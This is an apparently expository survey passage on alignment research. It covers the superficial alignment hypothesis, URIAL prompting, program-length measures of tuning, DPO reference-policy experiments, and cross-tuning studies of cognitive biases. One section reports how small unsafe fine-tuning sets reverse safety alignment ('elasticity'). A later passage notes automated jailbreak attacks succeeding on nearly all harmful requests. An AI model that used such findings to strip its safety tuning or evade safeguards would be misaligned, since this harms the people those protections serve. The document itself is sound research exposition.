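With stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did better than the official tuning. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 with Mistral's own SFT. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 with its official tuning. Lin and colleagues caution that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need tuning.

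### Tuning without instructions

SFT examples seem to teach a model both what a good answer looks like and which answer goes with which instruction. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from LIMA and trained only on the answers. They also tried training on a single narrow task. A model judge compared each resulting model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, so a 50 percent win rate would mean equal quality.

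| Change to Llama-2-7B | Wins against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| 1,030 answers without instructions | 43.3% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

A model trained only to write poems will give a sensible answer to a question about how US states got their names, but one trained on chess games answers nearly everything with a chess game.

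Hewitt and colleagues found part of the explanation in the base model's probabilities. For each instruction, they compared the probability Llama-2-7B gave to the proper answer with the probability it gave to an answer to some other instruction. The proper answer was more probable in 80.4 percent of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4 percent after. The base model already matches answers to instructions, but it gives all such answers a lower probability than other kinds of text. Training on answers alone makes them more probable as a group, and the model's existing ranking then favors the answer that fits the instruction.

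The three rules adjust the base model's probabilities while it writes. One makes the answer steadily more likely to end, another penalizes repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". At each token, the result has the form of the KL-penalized optimum, with the base model as the reference policy and the sum of the rules' scores as the reward. Removing any one rule cuts the win rate to between 10 and 16 percent.

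These results would be less surprising if the base model had already seen instructions with answers during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the training experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training on answers alone raised its win rate from 4.7 to 43.7 percent. Newer base models such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon do not allow the same check, because their developers deliberately included instructions with answers in the midtraining data.

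### Objections to the hypothesis

*LIMA* does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected to the vague wording and to the thin evidence, which included no benchmark tests. Without such tests, readers could not tell whether the model had an assistant's abilities or only sounded like an assistant. Lin and colleagues mention a related warning from Gudibande and colleagues (2023), who found that training open models to imitate systems such as ChatGPT does not always work well, and that factual content depends on a strong base model.

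*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) supplied the missing benchmarks. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama-3-8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school-level math word problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of new GSM8K problems and the math copy solved 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the judging prompt from *LIMA*, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the math copy 0.24 percent. A judge of this kind can rate a wrong answer higher because its tone is helpful. On questions that require combining two facts, though, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained for that task, which was also more accurate.

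Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning data, from 100 to about 10,000 examples, for base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose as a power law, in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. Accuracy had not leveled off after a few hundred examples, though it must eventually, because it can't exceed 100 percent.

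To see what the extra data taught, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors dropped sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. The first 100 examples had taught the model to lay out a solution step by step, but many of the steps were still wrong.

The researchers also tested the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after the Llama-3-8B training cutoff and used SFT to teach them to the base model and to a copy that had first trained on older two-step questions. On questions that required combining an event with another fact, the base model then answered 37 percent correctly and the copy answered 55 percent. Tuning can therefore add facts, and earlier tuning affects how well the model uses them.

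The objections are stronger against the claim that a small dataset brings out everything a base model can do than against the idea that pretraining matters most. In the same experiments, whichever base model was more accurate at a task with little data was still more accurate with a lot. Larger models also gained more from additional data. All of this concerns SFT, and a later section covers whether reinforcement learning adds abilities that a base model lacks.

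### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

In February 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave the hypothesis a precise form. They begin with a task T, which consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A program written from scratch to solve 90 percent of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to process ordinary language, plan a solution and calculate. If the program can use a language model's weights θ without counting their length, the length of the shortest program that reaches performance level δ is the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The amount of information the model contains about the task at that level is the difference between this length and the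 length of the shortest program that reaches δ without the model.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own but need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, but do not say how short the program must be or how high the score.

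**Measuring length.** No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers write working programs and measure those. The true minimum can only be shorter. Each program is a Python script plus whatever data it needs, and standard software libraries do not count. The programs are of three kinds, which correspond to the older types of evidence:

- A prompt program adds instructions or sample answers to the model's input.
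- A data program contains training examples and tunes the model on them before it answers.
- A weight program contains the numbers for a LoRA adapter, or for the whole tuned model.

The language model itself compresses the text in a prompt or data program. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Examples that the model already rates as likely therefore add little length. Weights take 16 bits each in the standard version. The measure excludes the effort of finding the program, so if a developer tries thousands of prompts, only the length of the best one counts.

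The main experiments start from SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, after the first stage of pretraining and before midtraining. The tasks are GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that can be checked automatically. Without adaptation, the three models solve between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raises Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, and most of those bits are the Python script. A similarly short program raises Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On IFEval, all three models need programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

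Prompts give the best results for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones, and adapter weights for the longest. The older arguments, which relied on few examples, few weights or prompts alone, therefore describe different parts of the same curve of performance against program length.

The last few points of performance require much longer programs than the first. Olmo 3 32B reaches 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, 6 points more than with a program roughly 1/275 as long. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levels off only at about 50 billion bits, which is about enough to store all of its 3 billion weights a second time.

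The researchers also compared training stages. Olmo 3 7B's best GSM8K score was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent with pretrained weights. Pretraining made the task solvable, but the pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent. Some of the effect of post-training may come from direct practice, since the post-training data for both models included the GSM8K and IFEval training sets.

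**Replies to the objections.** The definition removes most of the vagueness, though researchers must still choose what counts as a "short" program and a "high" score. It is also consistent with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A higher target score may need a longer program, and the redefined hypothesis does not claim that a few examples are enough to reach the maximum. Because the tasks are scored objectively, a model cannot do well on them just by having a pleasant tone.

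Vergara-Browne and colleagues also respond to Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), who trained only a model's output layer, found that the model did not perform well on GSM8K, and concluded that the task needs more than superficial knowledge. On the new measure, training only the output layer is inefficient because it produces long programs with low scores. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a better program could do. BitDelta is also inefficient. At 1 bit per weight, its update for a 3-billion-parameter model takes 3 billion bits, while the whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million.

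The measured lengths are upper bounds, so they can show that a short program is enough for a task but never that a long one is necessary. The experiments also do not measure how much information about a task the model contains, because nobody can estimate the length of the shortest program that works without a model.

### Reversing alignment

If alignment adds only a little to a pretrained model, a little further training should remove it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can return it close to its pre-alignment behavior using far less data than the alignment did.

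Ji and colleagues' explanation treats training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity among all the texts it learns. They prove that adding a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that older dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

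The proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. It also describes a model that compresses all the datasets together. Real training uses them one after another, which gives the latest data an advantage that the theorem doesn't account for.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained state is harder than moving it back. They saved three checkpoints during SFT, collected answers from each, and trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers (backward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets. Some gaps were large (0.159 against 0.202) and others tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two directions use different texts,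 so part of the gap could come from one set being more predictable.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. The researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews started out better but lost their advantage faster, and then their decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper for larger models and for checkpoints with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on these findings to choose which examples to use in later fine-tuning.

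The reverse training used unsafe answers and negative reviews, which pushed the model in the same direction as any tendency left from pretraining, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would train the aligned model on data unrelated to safety.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, ran such a test and proposed a different mechanism. Each SFT update raises the probability of the tokens in a training example and lowers the probability of what the model would otherwise have predicted. They split the change in the alignment score (the probability of an aligned answer) into the same two parts, a driving force from the training example and a rebound force from the model's own predictions.

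If nearly all of a model's answers are aligned, the lowering falls mostly on aligned answers, and the rebound force pushes the score down. In a simplified case, the force is

−a · N⁺ + (1 − a) · N⁻

where a is the probability of an aligned answer. N⁺ and N⁻ measure how narrow the model's aligned and misaligned answers are, as the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. Each would be 1 if the model always used the same token. With a at 0.9 and both at 0.5, the force is −0.4. If the aligned answers become more uniform and N⁺ rises to 0.8, it grows to −0.67. With a at 0.1 and both at 0.5 again, the force is +0.4, so a badly misaligned model should rebound towards alignment.

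The experimental results matched these predictions, although the researchers could not measure the forces directly in models of this size. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B were first trained on safe answers, then quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe ones. Models trained on misaligned answers became well-behaved again after a few steps of benign training. Safety also faded faster when the safe answers had followed a fixed template than when they had varied in style, even if the later training used only ordinary instructions. Safety tuning generally changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer.

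Huang and colleagues aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the alignment until the scores were close to the original baseline, and then, in a third stage, trained on the alignment data again. Models with longer initial alignment regained it faster, which elasticity does not explain. Similarly, a model that had apparently recovered from misaligned data became misaligned again within a few steps when retrained on it. Two models can therefore behave alike on the test and still differ in how easily further training changes them. The theory covers only SFT with limited data, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether it holds at industrial scale.

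### Cheap tuning and the choice of behavior

A few kilobytes of tuning can greatly change a model's behavior, so the fact that they were enough in these experiments doesn't show that the base model determines the rest. Program length measures only how much information it takes to specify a behavior. One bit can select between two opposite behaviors, and 10 bits can select among 1,024. For example, a developer could train a base model on 1,000 short replies to prompts like the moon prompt, or on 1,000 long ones. Both datasets would be small and both might work well, but the finished models would differ in reply length, which the data were meant to control.

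Several of the results above show such choices. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 without changing any weights, using a prompt in which one sample answer declines to help with torture. LIMA's training set included only 13 examples that partly or fully refused a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same base model became safer or more misaligned depending on the answers it trained on. Later sections cover small tuning sets that override what midtraining taught.

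The reversals seen in elasticity required new data, and a few hundred examples could push a model in either direction. They mostly show that a small dataset can undo the effect of an earlier small one, so elasticity does not mean that the base model determines the tuned model's behavior either.

The tasks that Vergara-Browne and colleagues study also have answers that nearly everyone would call right. For mathematics or translation, a developer wants the best performance the model can give, and how much tuning that takes depends largely on the base model. There is less agreement about whether to refuse a request, how long to make a reply or which political views to avoid. Pretraining data contain examples of many policies on such questions, and a little tuning can select one because the model can already follow all of them.

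The base model has more influence on answers to prompts that do not resemble the tuning data. Hewitt and colleagues compared their mathematics-trained model's answers to many instructions. The model used the layout and notation of the training problems when a prompt was close to them. It answered most other prompts in ordinary prose, and the only trace of its training was a tendency to end with four hash marks and a number.

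## Experiments that change the reference policy in preference optimization

In DPO, researchers can change only the reference policy while keeping the initial weights, prompts and answers the same. Most of these experiments use AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

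### The strength of the penalty

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) started from two SFT checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, one derived from Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, from Llama 2. They trained both with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 answer pairs built from GPT-4's scores. At first they used each checkpoint as its own reference and varied only beta.

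| Beta | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Unusable output |

Earlier DPO models built from these two checkpoints had used a beta of 0.1. Lowering beta, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, improved results until training broke down. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also scored best at 0.02, and its output became unusable at 0.001.

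With beta at 0.1, the trained Mistral model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 49.5 percent of held-out pairs, compared with 43.5 percent before training. Lowering beta to 0.005, which weakens the penalty, raised this share to 70.4 percent, but the win rate fell. The weaker penalty let the probabilities of a few tokens change by extreme factors. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so answers became longer. A penalty on whole answers does little to prevent such changes in single tokens.

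### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues then kept the initial weights and the pairs but replaced the reference with one of two stronger models. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has the same base model as their Mistral checkpoint, scores 20.55 on the benchmark, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 34.40.

| Initial weights and beta | Own checkpoint as reference | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
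|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 |
| Mistral, 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 |
| Mistral, best beta | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2, 0.1 | 9.38 | Unusable | 10.31 |
| Tulu 2, 0.01 | 7.86 | Unusable | 9.16 |
| Tulu 2, best beta | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

For the Mistral checkpoint at a beta of 0.1, changing only the reference policy moves the score by up to 8.6 points, more than the 6.5 points that ordinary DPO adds at the same beta. At a beta of 0.01, the effect shrinks to at most 1.8 points, as one would expect from the formula for the optimum.

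The strongest reference was not the best one for Mistral, and using Mistral Instruct as the reference made Tulu 2 much worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. They suggest that a shared architecture or similar pretraining data makes two models compatible. A shared tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, seems unnecessary, because Tulu 2 and Llama 3 have different ones.

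The log-ratio in the DPO loss is a likely explanation. If the reference is the model's own starting checkpoint, every pair starts with the same weight. An unrelated reference can differ from the model for reasons that have nothing to do with quality, such as the probability it assigns to a certain wording. These differences add up over the tokens of an answer. Le, Tran and colleagues note in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that log-probabilities from different model families can differ by hundreds of units for the same text.

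Suppose the reference's log-odds are 60 units above the model's for one pair and 60 units below for another. With beta at 0.1, the first pair starts with a weight of 0.998 and the second with 0.002, so the second has almost no effect on training. If the two models share their pretraining, more of the difference between them comes from the reference's better tuning.

The evidence for the compatibility rule is thin because it comes from only two starting checkpoints and two references. Tulu 2 gained only 0.7 points with Llama 3 as its reference, and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of about 0.8 for similar scores. Mistral's gain of 4 points is less likely to be due to chance, but it may be mostly imitation of the reference. The best run used a beta of 1 and scored 20.25, close to the reference's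 own 20.55. Even with a beta of 10, where a tiny shift beyond the reference's log-odds is enough to satisfy the labels, the score was 18.74.

### Updating the reference during training

As DPO trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does, that pair's weight in the gradient falls and learning slows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, describes this as a stale reference problem. Gorbatovski and colleagues address it with trust-region DPO, which updates the reference during training. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction α of the way toward the model's after every step. A hard update copies the model into the reference every τ steps, which resets every pair's weight to 0.5.

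They tested both on Llama 3 8B, starting either from their own SFT checkpoint or from Meta's Instruct release.

| Reference | Own SFT checkpoint | Instruct release |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5 | 24.9 |
| Fixed (ordinary DPO) | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| Soft update, α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| Hard update, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 42.8 |

The 9-point gain in the first column is probably off by an unknown amount, because the fixed-reference scores come from *SimPO* by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), where the SFT checkpoint scored 6.2, not 8.5. A sweep of α within Gorbatovski and colleagues' own runs is better evidence. The score rose from 17.2 at α = 0.1 to 21.6 at 0.5 and 27.3 at 0.8.

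The best update schedule varies considerably between models. With Pythia 2.8B, an older and smaller model, on a dialogue dataset, ordinary DPO beat hard updates every 64 steps by 51.0 to 29.6 percent in GPT-4's evaluation. Hard updates every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO by 41.8 to 34.2 percent. For Llama 3, setting α to 0.9 or updating the reference more often than every 16 steps made training unstable.

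If training always reached the optimum, moving the reference would do nothing that a lower beta couldn't. Copying the trained model into the reference and training again, for example, would give the same result as one round with half the beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared Pythia models that had moved equally far from the original SFT checkpoint, as measured by KL divergence. At large distances, GPT-4 gave models trained with a moving reference higher average ratings for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness than models trained with a fixed one. The result therefore depends on the path of training as well as the optimum.

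### The reference as a weight on each pair

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, start from the gradient of the DPO loss, in which each pair has the weight

λ = σ( β · [ log-odds of the chosen answer under the reference − log-odds under the model ] )

When the model and the reference start out identical, λ is 0.5 for every pair, so all pairs have equal weight at first. Pre-DPO first trains the model in the usual way, then uses the result as the reference and trains again from the original SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. Suppose the first round raised the share of short replies to the moon prompt from 20 to 65 percent, with beta at 0.5. In the second round, that pair starts with a weight of 0.73. Pairs that the first round failed to learn start closer to 0.5, or below it if the first round made the rejected reply more likely relative to the preferred one.

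Pre-DPO raised the win rate by 1.1 to 5.0 points, and by 2.5 on average, across four starting checkpoints from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Extra computation does not explain the gain. On two of the checkpoints, two passes of ordinary DPO over the data reached win rates of 11.0 and 35.2, while Pre-DPO reached 12.5 and 39.3 with the same amount of computation.

Another test by Pan and colleagues suggests how much of Pre-DPO's gain could be noise. They split UltraFeedback randomly into halves and trained the same checkpoint on each. Ordinary DPO scored 11.6 when trained on one half and 13.9 when trained on the other, a difference almost as large as Pre-DPO's average gain. Pre-DPO raised the first score by 2.3 points and the second by 0.2. Liu and colleagues had tried the same idea on their Mistral checkpoint, and the score rose from 16.24 to 16.75.

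### Several references, and references that select data

Le and colleagues train with two or three references at once. They considered an exact solution hard to derive and worked with a lower bound on the objective, which leads to a weighted harmonic mean of the references:

π_combined(y|x) ∝ 1 / [ α_1/π_1(y|x) + … + α_K/π_K(y|x) ]

This gives the reference that assigns an answer the lower probability even more influence than the geometric mean in the exact solution does. For the earlier pair of references, at 20 percent and 1 percent, the combined probability is 2.1 percent instead of 4.8 percent.

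The main test measures how often the trained model correctly identifies which of two new answers raters preferred. On the hardest dataset, a Llama 2 chat model trained with ordinary DPO did so 54 percent of the time. Adding a second reference from the Llama family raised this to 56 percent at best. Adding one from the Mistral family instead lowered it to 45 percent, but accuracy rose to 61 percent when the researchers clipped the Mistral model's log-probabilities to stay within 10 percent of the first reference's. This refines the compatibility rule, because it shows that a dissimilar reference can help more than a similar one if something limits how far it disagrees with the first.

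The accuracy measure is biased in the method's favor because it scores answers by the log-ratio between the model and the combined reference. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the references rather than from what the model learned. More direct evidence comes from a test on 300 dialogue prompts, where GPT-4o preferred the multi-reference model's answers by 45.0 to 31.3 percent.

The reference can also be used to select training pairs, in which case changing it changes the preference data as well as the anchor. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) compute the reference's average log-probability per token for both answers and keep a pair only if the two averages differ widely, whichever answer the reference favors. GPT-4's quality scores for the two answers also tend to differ more in these pairs. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1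 to 10, one Llama model scored 7.80 after training on 31 percent of the pairs and 7.40 after training on all of them. Two other models gained less than 0.2. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates training methods poorly, so these smaller gains may be due to chance.

### Training without a reference

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference term from the DPO loss. They prove that this is equivalent to using a reference that gives every answer the same probability, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Without the reference term, the Mistral checkpoint scored 12.84 at best, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. A third version, which used the probability of the answer without its prompt as the reference, scored 13.63.

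SimPO drops the reference but adds two other controls. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected) − γ )

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the answers' lengths in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Dividing by length matters most. Without it, the score of one Mistral model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the output became long and repetitive.

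Meng and colleagues compared methods starting from two kinds of checkpoint. They trained one kind themselves on a public SFT dataset and used the developer's Instruct release for the other.

| Starting checkpoint | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, public SFT data | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, public SFT data | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
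| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 |

SimPO scores about 4 to 6 points higher than DPO, while starting from the Instruct release adds 11 to 23 points with either method. For Llama 3, the worst of nine methods from the Instruct release (26.9) scores higher than the best from the other checkpoint (22.0). Each Instruct model also wrote the answers in its own preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights. Meng and colleagues attribute the gains to both the better initialization and the better data.

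The initial weights also limit how far SimPO moves a model, even though its objective has no KL penalty. The trained model's KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint stayed fairly small, which Meng and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to keep what they have learned. They warn that the model could still degenerate in principle.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that an SFT stage beforehand improves even ORPO and ASFT, which were designed to skip it. Meng and colleagues found the same for ORPO.

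The ranking of algorithms is less stable. In Pan and colleagues' runs, SimPO beat DPO when training started from checkpoints trained on public SFT data, but DPO was slightly ahead when it started from Instruct releases. Meng and colleagues found that many variants of DPO were no better than DPO once they tuned each method's settings. ORPO outscored an earlier DPO model that used a beta of 0.1, but Liu and colleagues' DPO run with a beta of 0.01 beat ORPO's score of 14.7. Some reported advantages of one algorithm over another therefore come from differences in tuning.

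### What the win rates measure

GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and a version of GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a model can raise its win rate by learning to write answers that GPT-4 scores highly, whether or not people would prefer them. Researchers also often tuned beta or the update schedule on the same benchmark they reported, which favors methods with more settings to tune. Nearly all the models have between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024.

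The effects are much smaller on tests with known answers. On MixEval, which tests knowledge and reasoning, Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama 3 model scored 71.2 with a fixed reference and 71.1 and 71.3 with the two kinds of moving reference, despite the 9-point gap in win rate. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Le and colleagues found that using three references instead of ordinary DPO's one raised a Llama model's score from 39.5 to 45.3 but lowered a Mistral model's from 53.3 to 51.4.

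Safety results are even scarcer. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two automated jailbreak attacks, which search for prompts that make a model answer harmful requests. One attack succeeded on every request, whether the model was trained with a fixed or a moving reference. For the other attack, the best single prompt template worked on 97 percent of questions against models trained with ordinary DPO and on 98 or 99 percent against those trained with a moving reference.

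## Experiments that cross base models with tuning data

To compare the starting model's influence with that of the data, researchers train each starting model on each dataset, which gives a grid of scores like those in the moon-prompt example. Changing only the reference policy doesn't allow this comparison, because the data stays fixed. Each cell needs at least one training run, so the published grids are small, usually two models by two datasets.

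Three such studies cover cognitive biases, politeness and the values of reward models. In each, models built from different starting models still differed after training on the same data. The size and causes of these differences are less certain.

### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment. In the framing effect, for example, people prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two are the same. Language models show many of these biases. Earlier studies had found biases in pretrained models and stronger ones in instruction-tuned models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether the biases come from pretraining or from SFT.

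The experiments used two base models with public training data and recipes, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The tuned release of OLMo-7B was trained on Tulu 2, a curated set of conversations also used for the Tulu 2 checkpoint in the previous section. The tuned release of T5-11B was trained on Flan, a collection of examples from more than 1,000 language tasks. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's release scored −0.32 and T5's scored 0.50 for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable instead of by its logic. Either the base model or the tuning data could explain this gap, since the releases differ in both.

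Cross-tuning separates the effect of the base model from the effect of the tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues trained two base models on each of two datasets, Flan and Tulu 2, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu 2, and they used LoRA instead of updating all the weights.

Each bias test compares a model's answers to two versions of a prompt. In the test for anchoring, the control version asks a quality manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The score is positive if the model then picks a higher share, which shows the bias, and negative if it picks a lower one. The full set covers 32 biases, and 30 of them have 1,000 test cases each.

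Training noise was considerable. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu 2 differed only in their seed, but scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias. The averages over three seeds for four of the 32 biases show how much the results varied.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
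| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Belief bias and the framing effect depend almost entirely on the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends on the tuning data, since OLMo and T5 both show it after tuning on Tulu 2 but not after tuning on Flan. The halo effect, in which one good trait influences the whole judgment, depends on the combination of the two, since Tulu 2 strengthens it in OLMo and weakens it in T5, compared with Flan.

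Itzhak and colleagues do not report shares of variance, but they can be calculated from the published averages. Over all 32 biases, the base model accounts for about 45 percent of the variance among the four combinations, the dataset for 30 percent and the interaction between them for 25 percent. Noise between seeds adds about the same amount to each part, and subtracting it raises the base model's share to roughly 55 percent. The base model is the largest single influence, but nearly half of the variance involves the tuning data.

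### Grouping models by their bias vectors

Itzhak and colleagues also compared the models' overall patterns of bias. They treated each model's list of 32 scores, called its bias vector, as a point in 32-dimensional space. The points should group by base model if pretraining shapes the biases, and by tuning dataset if the tuning data shape them.

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits the points. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The score is

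(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all models. It is 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 when a model is no closer to its own group than to the other one. The researchers also ran K-means, an algorithm that looks for groups without knowing the labels. They did the analysis twice, once with one number per bias and once with a separate number for each of the 200 scenarios in a bias test.

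| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model fits better than grouping by dataset in every column, and about as well as the groups that K-means finds. But 0.104 is a low score on a scale that goes up to 1. The average distance between two models is 1.327 when their bases differ and 1.183 when they share a base, which is 11 percent closer. Models that share a dataset are 4 percent closer. The evidence that the base model matters more than the dataset is much stronger than the evidence that tuning makes "only minor adjustments".

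The last column of the table comes from a check on six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Those groups had trained all the weights on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. This check matters because OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pretraining data. T5 is larger, several years older, and has a separate component for reading the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral are the same size and have similar architectures, yet grouping the models by base still worked better than grouping them by tuning data. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random split has a one in ten chance of matching the grouping by base.

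The cross-tuned models may understate the effect of the data because their training was light. The official T5 release, with all its weights tuned on the full Flan collection, scored 0.50 on belief bias. The versions that Itzhak and colleagues trained on the reduced Flan set averaged 0.10, much closer to the base model's −0.03. On in-group bias, the preference for members of one's own group, the official release scored 0.90 and the reproductions averaged 0.19. Across all biases, the official release and the reproductions correlated at 0.59 for T5 and 0.49 for OLMo. The researchers checked that their tuning achieved at least 85 percent of the official gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a model can achieve most of that gain without acquiring all of the biases.

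Both base models scored close to zero on belief bias before tuning and differed only afterwards. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out. A simpler explanation is that the base models may have been answering almost at random. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, the OLMo base model scored 28.6 percent and the T5 base model 23.0 percent. A model that picks answers almost at random in this format will show no bias, whatever it learned in pretraining. Testing a base model with the same questions as a tuned one can therefore miss much of what the two have in common.

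### Polite speech under two preference datasets

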